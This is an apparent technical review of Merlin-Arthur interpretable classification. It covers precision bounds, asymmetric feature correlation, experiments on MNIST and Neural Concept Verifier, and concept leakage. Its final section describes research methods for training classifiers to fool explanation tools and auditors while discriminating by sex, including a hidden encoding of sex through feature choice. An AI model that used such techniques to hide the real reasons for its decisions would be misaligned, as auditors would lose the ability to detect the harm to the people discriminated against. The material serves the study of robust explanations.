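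The presence of any fish is good evidence for the top class, because six of the seven images that contain fish belong to it. A particular fish is worthless as evidence, because it is just as likely to come from the seventh image, which is outside the top class and crowded with six fish. The failure rate doesn't reflect this, because the crowded image counts as only one failure even though Morgana can fool Arthur with any of its six fish.

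### Asymmetric feature correlation

To bound the precision over all the data, we need a measure of how much worse the individual features can be than the group. Wäldchen and colleagues call this measure asymmetric feature correlation (κ). It is large when a set of features is concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread over many inputs of the other.

Take a set *F* of features that might serve as evidence for one class, and consider only the inputs that contain at least one of them. For each feature *z* in the set, calculate

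$$\kappa(z, F) = \frac{\text{share of these inputs in the other class that contain } z}{\text{share of these inputs in the feature's own class that contain } z}$$

For the fish, the other class has only one such image, and it contains every fish, so the numerator is 1. The feature's own class has six such images, and each fish appears in only one of them, so the denominator is 1/6 and the ratio is 6.

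The ratio can differ between features, so the definition uses the highest ratio among the features from *F* in each own-class input that contains any, averaged over those inputs. The κ of the dataset is the highest such average for any set of features and either class. It is 6 for the fish and fruit. For the ring of six images in the counterexample to debate, it is 2, because the features B and C, which Arthur accepts as evidence for a boat, occur in two different boat images but in the same island image. A set with only one feature always gives a ratio of 1, so κ is at least 1.

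κ also can't exceed the number of features in the fullest input. The proof has each own-class input contribute its highest-ratio feature to the average. No feature is contributed more often than it occurs in that class, so each feature in an other-class input can add at most 1 to the total for that input. An input with six features adds at most 6.

How useful this limit is depends on what counts as a feature:

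| Features that Merlin may send | Number in one input |
|---|---|
| Any run of consecutive words from a ten-word sentence | 55 |
| Any patch of a fixed size and shape from a 28-by-28 image | At most 784 |
| Any 40 pixels from a 28-by-28 image | About 10<sup>67</sup> |
| Any set of pixels from a 28-by-28 image | About 10<sup>236</sup> |

If a feature can be any set of pixels, the limit is useless, and κ can actually grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Suppose one class consists of an entirely red image, and the other of every image in which exactly half the pixels are red. If a feature is a set of red pixels covering half the image, each feature occurs in only one half-red image, while the entirely red image contains them all. κ is then 252 for images with ten pixels and 184,756 for images with twenty.

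*Neural Concept Verifier* bounds κ by the number of concepts active in an input. This would be correct if Merlin sent one concept at a time, but in one of the paper's experiments Merlin sends 12 of 64 concept values together. Each feature is then a combination of 12 values, and each image contains about 3 trillion such combinations.

In the blog post *Interactive Classification 3*, Wäldchen expects κ to be small in real datasets. Even where κ is large, Merlin and Arthur would have to find the right set of features, which Wäldchen proved is computationally hard in the worst case, and those features would have to work on the test set as well as the training set. Wäldchen acknowledges that this reasoning is speculative and that nobody has verified it on real data.

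### Relative success rate

With photographs, Morgana can't try every feature, so its failure to fool Arthur may only mean that it didn't search well enough. Wäldchen and colleagues show that it is enough for Morgana to be about as good as Merlin at finding the features that Merlin uses.

Their measure, the relative success rate α, compares how often Morgana and Merlin convince Arthur. Some photographs of islands may contain a feature that Merlin uses to convince Arthur of "boat". If Morgana convinces Arthur of "boat" on 40 percent of those islands, and Merlin does so on 80 percent of the boats that contain such a feature, the ratio is 0.5. We calculate the same ratio for "island", and α is the lower of the two. Morgana isn't penalized for missing features that Merlin never uses, even if they would have fooled Arthur.

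α can be close to zero even when Merlin and Arthur make no errors at all. In an example from the paper, simplified here, the images of one class have exactly 40 bright pixels, whose brightness values always add up to the same total. Each has a counterpart in the other class with the same 40 pixels and hundreds of other bright ones. Merlin sends all 40 bright pixels from the sparse image, and any 41 bright pixels from the dense one. Arthur checks whether it has received 41 pixels or 40 with the right total, and is always correct.

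The 40 pixels are worthless as evidence, because they occur in an image of each class. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find 40 pixels with the right total among the hundreds in a dense image. This is a form of the subset sum problem, which no known method always solves quickly. Merlin can find his 40 easily, because a sparse image has no other bright pixels. With a weak Morgana, the measured soundness would therefore be perfect, even though a Morgana who always found the right pixels would fool Arthur on every dense image.

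If Morgana tries features at random, α can be as low as about *n*/*K*, where *n* is the number of tries and *K* is the number of features in the input. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) Wäldchen and colleagues recommend giving Morgana an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's, such as the same optimiser with more steps or more starting points. They argue that α should then be reasonably large for real data. But this precaution wouldn't help with the bright pixels, where Merlin doesn't need to search.

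### The main bound

The second theorem gives a lower bound on Merlin's average precision over all of the data. To calculate the average precision, we would pick inputs at random, let Merlin choose a feature from each, and average the precision of those features. The theorem states that

$$\text{average precision} \ \ge\ 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \kappa\,\varepsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

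| Symbol | Meaning | Can we measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| ε<sub>c</sub> | Completeness error: how often Arthur fails to give the correct class on Merlin's features, in the worse class | Yes |
| ε<sub>s</sub> | Soundness error: how often Arthur names the wrong class on Morgana's features, in the worse class | Yes, for a particular Morgana |
| *B* | Class imbalance: the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one | Yes |
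| κ | Asymmetric feature correlation of the dataset | Not in general |
| α | Relative success rate of Morgana | Not in general |

The proof is easiest to follow with an example of 1,000 boats and 1,000 islands, where both errors are 0.1 and κ and α equal 1.

1. Merlin convinces Arthur on at least 900 boats. Collect the features that did so.
2. Morgana fools Arthur on at most 100 islands. If Morgana always finds a collected feature where there is one, at most 100 islands contain any of them. The ratio of islands to boats is therefore at most 1 to 9 for the whole collection. An α of 0.5 would double this limit.
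3. The ratio for the individual features can be higher than for the collection, on average by a factor of up to κ. Here κ is 1, so it is still at most 1 to 9.
4. If a feature occurs in one island for every nine boats, a tenth of the images that contain it are islands. This costs 0.1 of precision.
5. Merlin may have failed on up to 100 boats. The proof assumes that the features it sent from those have a precision of zero, which costs another 0.1.

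The same steps apply to the islands, so the average precision is at least 0.8. If κ is 5, the ratio in step 3 can be as high as 5 to 9. Up to 5/14 of the images that contain a feature could then be islands, and the lower bound on average precision falls to 0.54.

The table gives the bound for balanced classes and the information it guarantees. κ and α affect the bound only through the ratio κ/α, so a dataset with κ = 2 and a perfect Morgana (α = 1) gets the same bound as one with κ = 1 and α = 0.5.

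| κ/α | Precision, both errors 0.1 | Information (bits) | Precision, both errors 0.01 | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.05 | None | 0.65 | 0.07 |

With both errors at 0.1, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss once κ/α reaches about 6. With both errors at 0.01, this doesn't happen until κ/α reaches about 95. The guarantee for a very complete and sound classifier can therefore tolerate a fair amount of uncertainty about the dataset, but not the exponentially large values that κ can take in theory.

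In the fish and fruit example, both errors are 1/7, κ is 6 and α is 1. The theorem's lower bound on precision is 0.36, and the true precision is 0.5. This gap shrinks towards zero as more kinds of fish and fruit are added, so the bound is almost tight for some datasets.

### From precision to information

The step from precision to mutual information uses the entropy formula *H* from the beginning:

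$$\text{average information} \ \ge\ H(\text{class}) - H(\text{average precision})$$

For balanced classes, *H*(class) is 1 bit. At a precision of 0.8, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.72 bits, and subtracting this from 1 bit gives the 0.28 bits in the table.

This is a lower bound because the entropy curve is an arch, so the average entropy of several features is never higher than the entropy at their average precision. Suppose that half of Merlin's features have a precision of 1 and the other half have a precision of 0.6. The average is still 0.8, but the features now carry 0.51 bits on average. (Deiseroth and colleagues later built a score for language models, the Explained Information Fraction, on this kind of bound.)

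A high average precision limits how many features can have low precision, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the feature behind a particular decision. If the average is at least 0.8, then at least half of Merlin's features have a precision of 0.6 or more. If it is at least 0.98, then at least 80 percent have a precision of 0.9 or more. This follows from Markov's inequality, which also implies that no more than a fifth of a population can earn at least five times the average income.

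Unbalanced classes make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose that 90 percent of the photographs show boats, with both errors still at 0.1 and κ and α equal to 1. The bound on precision falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. But the uncertainty about the class is just 0.47 bits before seeing the features, and a precision of 0.79 allows for 0.74 bits afterwards. The theorem therefore guarantees no information about the class, although the features may well be informative.

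### Testing the bound on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the bound with the actual precision on MNIST, first for the digits 2 and 4, then for 6 and 9. The images are simple enough for small features to recur, so they could estimate the precision by counting. One feature that Merlin selected from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all of them 2s.

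The researchers trained the players with masks of different sizes in three main set-ups. Merlin and Morgana were both optimisers, both U-Nets, or Merlin was a U-Net and Morgana an optimiser. The researchers then calculated the bound from the measured completeness and soundness. For κ and α, they assumed only that both are of order 1. The paper doesn't give the values of κ and α used for the plotted bound, but the researchers presumably set both to 1.

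The bound was close to the counted precision for large masks but fell far below it for very small ones. One reason is Arthur's tendency to give up on one of the two classes. Suppose he is right on 95 percent of the 6s but abstains on most of the 9s and is right on only 30 percent. Completeness is then 30 percent, so the bound can't exceed 0.30, even if nearly all of Merlin's features are excellent. Using each digit's own completeness in the proof and averaging the two results would raise this limit to about 0.63.

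The bound was tightest when Merlin and Morgana used the same method. It was too pessimistic in the hybrid set-up, where only Morgana can run a new search on each test image.

The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for the digits 6 and 9, and the bound was always below the counted precision. They take this as evidence that κ and α are moderate. The result shows that the trained players weren't exploiting a large κ. But κ is defined by the worst set of features in the dataset, and a Merlin that never finds this set can have a high precision however large κ is. The experiment therefore supports the bound as a practical estimate for players trained in this way, but it doesn't show that κ is small for these digits. It also had to use a dataset in which one can count the matching images, and on such a dataset the bound isn't needed because the precision can be calculated directly.

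### Small and biased test sets

The theorem concerns the true error rates, while a test set only gives estimates of them. Wäldchen and colleagues add a margin to both errors:

$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2N}}$$

Here η is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. The paper defines *N* as the size of the whole test set, but *N* should be the number of test inputs in the relevant class, because each error rate is an average within one class.

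In the earlier example with 1,000 boats and 1,000 islands, completeness was 91 percent and soundness was 95 percent. Without a margin, and with κ and α equal to 1, the bound on precision is 0.86, which guarantees 0.41 bits of information. For 95 percent confidence, the margin is 0.047. Adding it to both error rates lowers the bound to 0.76 and the guaranteed information to 0.21 bits. With 10,000 images of each class, the margin would be 0.015 and the guarantee 0.34 bits.

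The margin is valid only if the test images played no part in choosing the networks. In their census experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues used the test set to choose which pretrained Arthur to continue with, so the margin wouldn't strictly apply there. The margin also doesn't account for a stronger Morgana.

A test set can also be biased. In PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs, water is a strong indicator of boats, but plenty of water in the world has no boats. Suppose that a patch of water has a precision of 0.95 in the dataset and 0.5 in the world. Merlin can then send water from boat photographs, and completeness and soundness can both be high on the test set.

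The theorem is still useful in this case. A feature's precision in the world is at least its precision in the dataset minus the difference between the two. If the bound guarantees that most of Merlin's features are precise in the dataset, each of those is either informative in the world or misrepresented in the dataset. (The printed lemma multiplies κ by α where it should divide.) A person who sees Merlin send water as evidence for a boat can therefore tell where the dataset might be biased, but not by how much, because that depends on data outside the dataset.

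### More than two classes

Both theorems assume two classes and exactly one correct class for each input. The second assumption nearly holds for predicting income from the census data, where 0.6 percent of records have the same attributes as another record but a different income.

*Neural Concept Verifier* applies the bound to many classes by turning each class into a separate question, such as "is this a boat or something else?" Each class then has its own completeness error, soundness error, κ, α and imbalance, which give a bound on how informative Merlin's features are about that question. These bounds don't directly guarantee anything about Arthur's choice among all the classes.

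These questions are very unbalanced when there are many classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, as in the image dataset ImageNet, only one image in a thousand shows a boat. The answer to "boat or anything else?" then has only 0.011 bits of entropy, and always answering "anything else" is right 99.9 percent of the time. The bound on precision therefore guarantees information only if it exceeds 0.999. Since the formula subtracts the whole completeness error, completeness would have to be above 99.9 percent even if Morgana never fooled Arthur.

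*Neural Concept Verifier* therefore doesn't calculate the bound for its experiments. It reports completeness and soundness, and treats the theorem as an idealised description of what the training is meant to achieve. The precision is also hard to check by counting. For photographs, the concepts are similarity scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase, and two images almost never have exactly the same scores. Counting the images that share a feature would find only the image it came from, so every feature would have perfect precision, however uninformative the concepts were.

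## How does this training compare with ordinary classifier training?

Ordinary training has one player and one loss. The classifier receives the whole input, and training lowers the average of −log *A*(correct). The Merlin-Arthur game also fits in one line, if we combine the losses of its three players:

$$\min_{\text{Arthur, Merlin}}\ \max_{\text{Morgana}}\ \text{average of}\ \big[(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{Merlin}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{Morgana}}\big]$$

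This training differs from ordinary classifier training because Arthur sees only a small part of each input, and because an opponent makes one of the two selections he trains on. If both selectors had to send every pixel, they would send the same picture, and Arthur would do best by always giving the correct label, as in ordinary training.

The opponent also makes progress harder to judge. In ordinary training, a lower loss on held-out data usually means a better classifier. In the game, Arthur's loss can rise because Morgana has found a new attack, or fall because Morgana's training has gone wrong.

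After ordinary training, a checker can measure the classifier's accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure the reasons for its decisions. The game adds soundness, which, together with completeness, bounds how informative the features are, under the assumptions discussed in the last section. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that standard classifiers may be easier to train or more accurate, but they don't report how large the difference is on their digit data.

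### Soundness and adversarial robustness

Morgana plays much the same role as the attacker in adversarial training, a common way to make classifiers robust. In both cases, the classifier minimises a loss that an opponent maximises. In adversarial training, the attacker looks for a change δ to an image *x*, smaller than some limit ε, that maximises the classifier's loss on *x* + δ. The classifier then trains on the altered images.

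A perturbation has to be tiny but can add something that was never in the photograph, whereas Morgana can only hide parts of the photograph, though it can hide 97 percent of it.

Neither robustness nor soundness implies the other. A classifier that answers "boat" for any patch of sea, even with a little noise added, is robust to that noise, but Morgana can fool it with sea from any photograph of an island. An Arthur that accepts only hulls may be perfectly sound on ordinary photographs, yet an attacker might still make an imperceptible change to a patch of sea that causes Arthur's network to treat it as a hull. Soundness doesn't rule out this attack, because Morgana works with unaltered photographs.

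### Replacing pixels with concepts

The broadest comparison with ordinary training is in *Neural Concept Verifier*, which Turan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In their system, a pretrained network called the concept extractor first turns each image into a list of concept values. This network stays frozen during training. Merlin and Morgana each choose a fixed number of these values, and Arthur decides from the chosen values alone.

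For photographs, the extractor is CLIP. It scores each image against the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions, and a selector sends 32 phrases with their scores. For CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, the extractor is the system from *Neural Concept Binder*, which learns without concept labels to describe objects by clusters of properties. A selector sends 12 of its 64 values.

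The training is otherwise nearly the same as before. The two terms in Morgana's loss add up to exactly the loss that Wäldchen and colleagues used, although Turan and colleagues describe it as slightly modified, with a switching target and an extra penalty term.

Training is easier with concepts than with pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and selecting one instead of another rarely changes what Arthur can recognise. Selecting the score for "fedora" can change a great deal, so the selectors get clearer feedback. The extractor also processes each image only once, after which small two-layer networks can play the game on the stored scores. Concepts are also easier for people to interpret, because a list of phrases is easier to read than a scatter of pixels.

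Concept bottleneck models classify from concepts, usually with a linear classifier that gives each concept a weight and adds up the results. A linear classifier is easy to inspect but can't express some simple rules, such as whether an image contains exactly one blue shape. In a toy test of that rule with perfectly detected shapes and colours, a linear classifier was right 67.7 percent of the time and a small nonlinear network 98.2 percent. Arthur is therefore nonlinear, which means the reader can see which concepts Arthur received but not how Arthur combined them.

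### Accuracy on five datasets

The researchers compared their system with ResNets (standard image classifiers trained on whole images), a Merlin-Arthur classifier that works on pixels, and linear and nonlinear concept models without selectors. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet-1k has larger ones in 1,000 classes. COCOLogic has real photographs whose classes follow logical rules about the objects in them. In table cells with two numbers, the second is soundness.

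| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.5 | 76.0 | 65.8 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Merlin-Arthur on pixels | 15.3 / 96.3 | 35.1 / 99.7 | 42.6 / 97.7 | 96.6 / 99.99 | 97.6 / 99.9 |
| Linear concept model | 75.4 | 68.6 | 58.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| Nonlinear concept model | 79.3 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| Neural Concept Verifier | 83.3 / 99.99 | 67.0 / 99.9 | 75.4 / 97.9 | 98.9 / 100 | 97.9 / 100 |

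We can compare the first numbers directly because completeness is the same as accuracy here. Merlin doesn't receive the true label at test time, and the researchers average completeness over all inputs instead of taking the worse class.

The pixel game did almost as well as a ResNet on the artificial scenes but very badly on photographs. Its result on CIFAR-100 also shows that a classifier can score high on soundness by abstaining, even if it is rarely right. Arthur was right on only 15.3 percent of images with Merlin's help, and presumably no more often with Morgana choosing the pixels. Since it avoided a wrong label on 96.3 percent of Morgana's selections, it must have abstained on at least about 81 percent of them.

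The 66-point gap to the ResNet doesn't fairly measure how much the game itself hurts performance. On CIFAR-100, the selectors could send only 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels, and Arthur was a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the ResNet-50 it was compared with. On ImageNet, the selectors could send 1,000 pixels, or 2 percent of the image. On the artificial scenes, where the game worked, they could send up to 9 percent.

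The appendix gives a rough idea of how larger masks might affect accuracy. Variational Information Pursuit, a method that uncovers an image one square patch at a time, reaches about 60 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 after seven patches, which together cover at most 448 pixels. The comparison is loose because that method has no adversary. The researchers don't report results for the pixel game on CIFAR-100 with larger masks or with Merlin alone, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from Morgana and how much from the tiny masks.

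### The same concepts without the game

On CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, the new system is more accurate than the ResNet and both concept models. Some of this advantage may come from CLIP, which had already learned from a huge number of captioned images, while the ResNet for CIFAR-100 was trained without captions. The results therefore don't establish that the game itself preserves or improves accuracy.

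The comparison with the concept models in the table is also inconclusive. On photographs, the concept models received encodings from SpLiCE, which describes each image as a mixture of a few phrases and discards the rest, whereas Merlin could choose from all 10,000 CLIP scores. Turan and colleagues write that the methods they compare on each dataset share an extractor, so that any difference comes from the game, but this is only partly true for photographs.

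The appendix includes a matched comparison. Before the game starts, the researchers train Arthur on all 10,000 scores without selectors. A table lists its accuracy at that point next to the results for different numbers of selected concepts.

| Scores that Arthur receives | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.3 | 56.0 |
| 8 | 71.2 | 61.0 |
| 16 | 81.8 | 64.6 |
| 32 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| 64 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
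| All 10,000, without selectors | 86.0 | 77.1 |

Playing the game with 32 concepts lowers accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 points on ImageNet. On COCOLogic, accuracy falls from 81.4 to 75.4 percent, though the 75.4 is an average over classes and the 81.4 may not be. Without the game, the same small network is more accurate than the ResNet on all three datasets, which suggests that the new system's lead over the ResNet comes from CLIP.

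Turan and colleagues attribute the weak ImageNet result to the added difficulty of training and the small benefit of a nonlinear classifier on that dataset. Results in the appendix suggest that the limit on the number of concepts matters more. Accuracy rises each time that limit is raised, and a nonlinear classifier that receives all the concepts scores ten points higher.

Morgana seems to account for little of the loss. When the researchers set γ to 0, so that Morgana had no effect on Arthur's training, completeness stayed about the same as with higher values.

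On the artificial scenes, the nonlinear concept model in the main table is a matched comparison because it has the same scores and accuracy as Arthur before the game. The game raised accuracy by 0.8 points on CLEVR-Hans3 and by 0.1 on CLEVR-Hans7. But Arthur also made up to 50 more passes through the data during the game, and there is no control in which Arthur trained for longer without selectors.

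### How much does 99.9 percent soundness mean?

On ImageNet, Arthur fails to give the correct label on 33 percent of images when given Merlin's concepts, either by abstaining or by naming a wrong class. Whenever Arthur names a wrong class, Morgana could send the same 32 concepts from that image and get the same wrong answer, so the best possible Morgana fools Arthur at least as often as Merlin does by accident. It is puzzling, then, that the trained Morgana fooled Arthur on only 0.06 percent of images.

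Either Arthur abstains on nearly all of those 33 percent, or Morgana misses attacks that Merlin finds by accident. The paper doesn't separate abstentions from wrong labels, so we can't be sure which. But training penalises Arthur for abstaining on Merlin's selections, so at least some of the failures are probably wrong labels. Counting the wrong labels would take no new training and would give an upper limit on the true soundness.

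There are other reasons to think this Morgana is weak. As described, it is a small network that doesn't receive the true label and gets one attempt per image. It also trains under different rules from the test, since a selector can turn each score up or down by any amount during training but can only send or hide each score in the test. In some of their experiments, Wäldchen and colleagues ran an optimiser on every image, which would be a harder test here too.

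Morgana can still fool an Arthur that wasn't trained against her. With γ = 0, soundness was 37.9 percent on CIFAR-100 and 10.4 percent on ImageNet. Any training against Morgana raised soundness almost to the level in the main table.

This can mean that Arthur learned to require good evidence, or that Arthur learned to recognise Morgana's style. If Morgana tends to choose combinations of concepts that Merlin never would, Arthur can abstain on those and still trust Merlin. Completeness would then stay the same, as it did here. On the MNIST digits, however, Morgana's presence lowered accuracy at small mask sizes. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that their soundness figures apply only to the adversary they trained.

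### Training time and stability

The researchers give approximate training times on a single graphics processor:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 25–30 minutes | 1.5 days | 50 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Merlin-Arthur on pixels | 1.3 days | 3 days | 4 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Linear concept model | 10–15 minutes | 4 hours | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
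| Neural Concept Verifier | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Training the game on pixels takes about twice as long as training a ResNet for ImageNet, and more than 60 times as long for CIFAR-100. Training it on concepts is faster than training the ResNet for every dataset in the table. Turan and colleagues report that the concept game is one to three orders of magnitude faster than the pixel game, but their figures for the three photograph datasets give a factor of between 14 and 94. The times also exclude the one-time training of CLIP.

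Stability is harder to compare because the spread between runs depends on the dataset. On COCOLogic, the standard deviation was 3.2 points for the new system and 0.6 for the nonlinear concept model, although the ResNet varied as much as the new system. On ImageNet, all the concept methods varied very little between runs.

With eight concepts on CIFAR-100, validation accuracy averaged 71.2 percent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. Nine runs near 78 percent and one below 10 would produce roughly these numbers. Accuracy on the training images differed by only a few points across the runs, and soundness was 99.95 percent with hardly any variation, so neither measure would have revealed the problem.

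### Does the game discourage shortcuts?

A shortcut is a clue that works in the training data but not elsewhere, like the watermark on the dogs. One version of CLEVR-Hans has built-in shortcuts. In its training images, for example, grey cubes are associated with one class, although grey is not part of the rule that defines that class. The test images don't have this association.

The researchers trained three kinds of concept model on this data, replacing part of it with clean images, which lack the shortcut. One percent of the data is 105 images. The table gives accuracy on the clean test images.

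| Share of clean images | Linear, Hans3 | Nonlinear, Hans3 | Neural Concept Verifier, Hans3 | Linear, Hans7 | Nonlinear, Hans7 | Neural Concept Verifier, Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| 1% | 91.0 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 85.4 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 96.1 | 98.9 | 86.4 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| 20% | 93.5 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 87.2 | 97.0 | 97.7 |

Turan and colleagues write that their system has the highest test accuracy in every setting, but in their table the nonlinear concept model is 0.8 points better on CLEVR-Hans3 without clean images. Their system also loses more accuracy there when the shortcut disappears, 5.2 points against 3.7 for the concept model. On CLEVR-Hans7, their system is ahead even without clean images.

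This mixed result fits the theory. Like the water around boats, grey cubes are precise features in the training data, so the game doesn't discourage Merlin from sending them. A few clean images can change this by giving Morgana counterexamples, and the new system improves quickly with the first 105 of them. On CLEVR-Hans3, its accuracy rises by 2.9 points, while the nonlinear concept model doesn't improve.

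However, it isn't clear that Morgana caused the improvement. Arthur also trained for longer than the nonlinear concept model and received only 12 of the 64 values, and either difference could matter. Repeating the experiment with γ = 0 could have separated these effects, but the paper reports that test only for the photographs.

### What does a concept score stand for?

When Merlin sends pixels, Arthur receives nothing from the rest of the image. When Merlin sends concepts, information from anywhere in the image can reach Arthur, because CLIP computes every concept's score from the whole image. A high score for "rodeo" may reflect a hat, a fence or the dust in the background. We know that Arthur used the score, but not what in the image produced it.

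Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, show how poorly a score's name can describe what it measures. CUB is a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, in which people marked attributes such as wing colour. The best classifier trained on these annotations alone identified the species 37.5 percent of the time. Popular concept models, which are supposed to base their predictions on the same attributes, exceed 70 percent.

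Only one person marked each photograph, so the annotations are noisy and 37.5 percent isn't a strict ceiling. But the researchers also rebuilt a concept model to compute each score from a small patch of the image. The accuracy with which they could predict species from the scores then fell from 72 to 43 percent. Much of the extra accuracy had apparently come from parts of the image outside the named body part. Even the local scores weren't reliable, because models trained with one set of labels per species used the bird's head to score concepts about its wings and tail.

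The concepts' names may not matter to accuracy at all. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law, and linear concept models still reached more than 85 percent accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet. This is possible because these models multiply the image's encoding by one matrix to get the concept scores, then multiply those scores by a second matrix to get the labels. Two matrices in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the concepts in between needn't restrict the classifier.

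Arthur is nonlinear, so this algebra doesn't carry over exactly. But each CLIP score is still a linear measurement of the image's encoding, and 10,000 of them probably preserve nearly all of its information, whatever the phrases are. So Arthur's high accuracy without selectors isn't evidence that the phrases are meaningful. Sending only 32 scores is a much tighter limit, but Turan and colleagues don't report how accurate Arthur would be with 32 random strings, which would be interesting to know.

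This question can't be answered by measuring soundness. If the score for a random string differs between boats and islands, it is informative about the class, and Morgana may be unable to exploit it. The game tests whether a score is related to the class, but a reader also needs the score to reflect what the phrase means.

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, call such a mismatch leakage and warn that it is hard to detect because it doesn't hurt performance. In one of their examples, a model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". Continuous scores, such as CLIP's, leak more readily than yes-or-no concepts, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept models.

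### Can people use the concepts?

To illustrate their explanations, Turan and colleagues list the five concepts that Merlin chose most often in 32 images from each of six ImageNet classes. For "cowboy hat", these are "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For "candle", they are "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover".

Most of these phrases make sense, but the linear concept model's lists for the same classes are at least as easy to read. The readability comes from the vocabulary, which both methods share. The researchers chose classes for which both methods gave meaningful concepts, and note that quality varies across the other classes.

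In the candle example, Merlin can support the label "candle" with the concept "candle" because the researchers didn't remove class names from the vocabulary. That is informative, but someone who doubts the label learns only that CLIP also detected a candle. Arthur also bases each decision on 32 phrases with their scores, and a low score can count as evidence too, so what Arthur received is much harder to read than a list of five phrases without scores.

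The paper has no experiment with human readers, so its claim that concepts give clearer explanations than pixels rests on examples like these. By contrast, Chang and colleagues tested their selections on people, as did Jethani and colleagues. Knab and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Neural Concept Verifier, found that user studies of concept models are scarce. Existing studies often test whether the concepts' names are meaningful, but seldom whether people can use the explanations to make decisions or find a model's mistakes.

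## Can a selector and a classifier still hide the real reason for a decision?

The private codes in systems such as L2X emerged unintentionally. But an employer that wants to reject women without admitting it has a motive to create one deliberately, to mislead an auditor who checks whether the evidence shown for each decision is the real reason for it.

### Fooling explanations of ordinary classifiers

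An auditor who relies on explanations computed after training is fairly easy to mislead. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, estimate how much each part of the input matters by randomly changing a data point and recording how the output changes. Many of the changed points don't resemble real data. Wäldchen and colleagues describe an attack in which the classifier discriminates against real people but follows a harmless rule on these artificial points, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

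Another attack makes a misleading explanation part of the training objective. Wäldchen and colleagues tried this on their census data, which includes each person's education and working hours. They trained a small network to predict each person's sex, as a stand-in for an employer that accepts only men. The network minimised

$$L + \beta_1\,\lVert r_{\text{sex}}\rVert - \beta_2\,\lVert r_{\text{other}}\rVert$$

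where *L* is the prediction loss, *r*<sub>sex</sub> is the importance that the explanation method gives to the "sex" entry, and *r*<sub>other</sub> is the importance it gives to everything else. The network therefore had to predict sex accurately while making the explanation point elsewhere.

The researchers attacked six methods: Integrated Gradients, Saliency, DeepLift, DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation, and Input X Gradient. All six ranked "sex" as the most important entry for an unmanipulated network, which was right 100 percent of the time. The manipulated networks were still right about 98 percent of the time, but none of the methods highlighted "sex" strongly. These networks must have used the entry, because a network trained without it was right only 75 percent of the time.

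The researchers trained a separate network against each method, so the experiment doesn't show that one network can fool all six. An auditor who compared several methods might therefore notice that their results conflict.

### A classifier that accepts only men

Wäldchen and colleagues then tried to hide the same discrimination in a Merlin-Arthur classifier. They removed "marital status" and "relationship", which are closely tied to sex, and a column they considered meaningless. That left 11 entries per person, including "sex", and Merlin could send only one of them. The test set had 9,826 people, half of them men.

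To make Merlin hide the reason, the researchers changed its loss to

$$L_{\text{Merlin}} + \beta\,\lVert s_{\text{sex}}\rVert$$

where *s*<sub>sex</sub> is the part of the mask that covers "sex". Sending that entry now costs Merlin an extra β. As before, γ is the weight of Morgana's term in Arthur's loss.

| γ | β | What Merlin sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "Sex" | High completeness, with the reason in plain view |
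| 0 | 3.5 | "Education" for men, "hours per week" for women | High completeness, but Morgana can exploit the code |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | "Sex" | High completeness, with the reason in plain view |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other entries | Completeness falls to 0.45 |

With γ = 0 and β = 3.5, Merlin signals a person's sex by whether he sends education or working hours, as in the sea-and-sky code. To an auditor who looked only at the features, the classifier would seem to rely on education and working hours themselves. Because every record has both entries, Morgana can send a man's working hours or a woman's education and make Arthur name the wrong sex.

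Once Arthur has to be sound, the same penalty no longer stops Merlin from sending "sex". Merlin's loss is logarithmic, so if Arthur is certain when it receives "sex", sending it with a penalty of 3.5 gives a lower loss only when every other entry would give the correct class a probability below about 3 percent. Arthur had apparently learned to assign probabilities that low when it received the other entries. Raising the penalty to β = 10 lowers the threshold to 0.005 percent, so Merlin nearly always sends something else.

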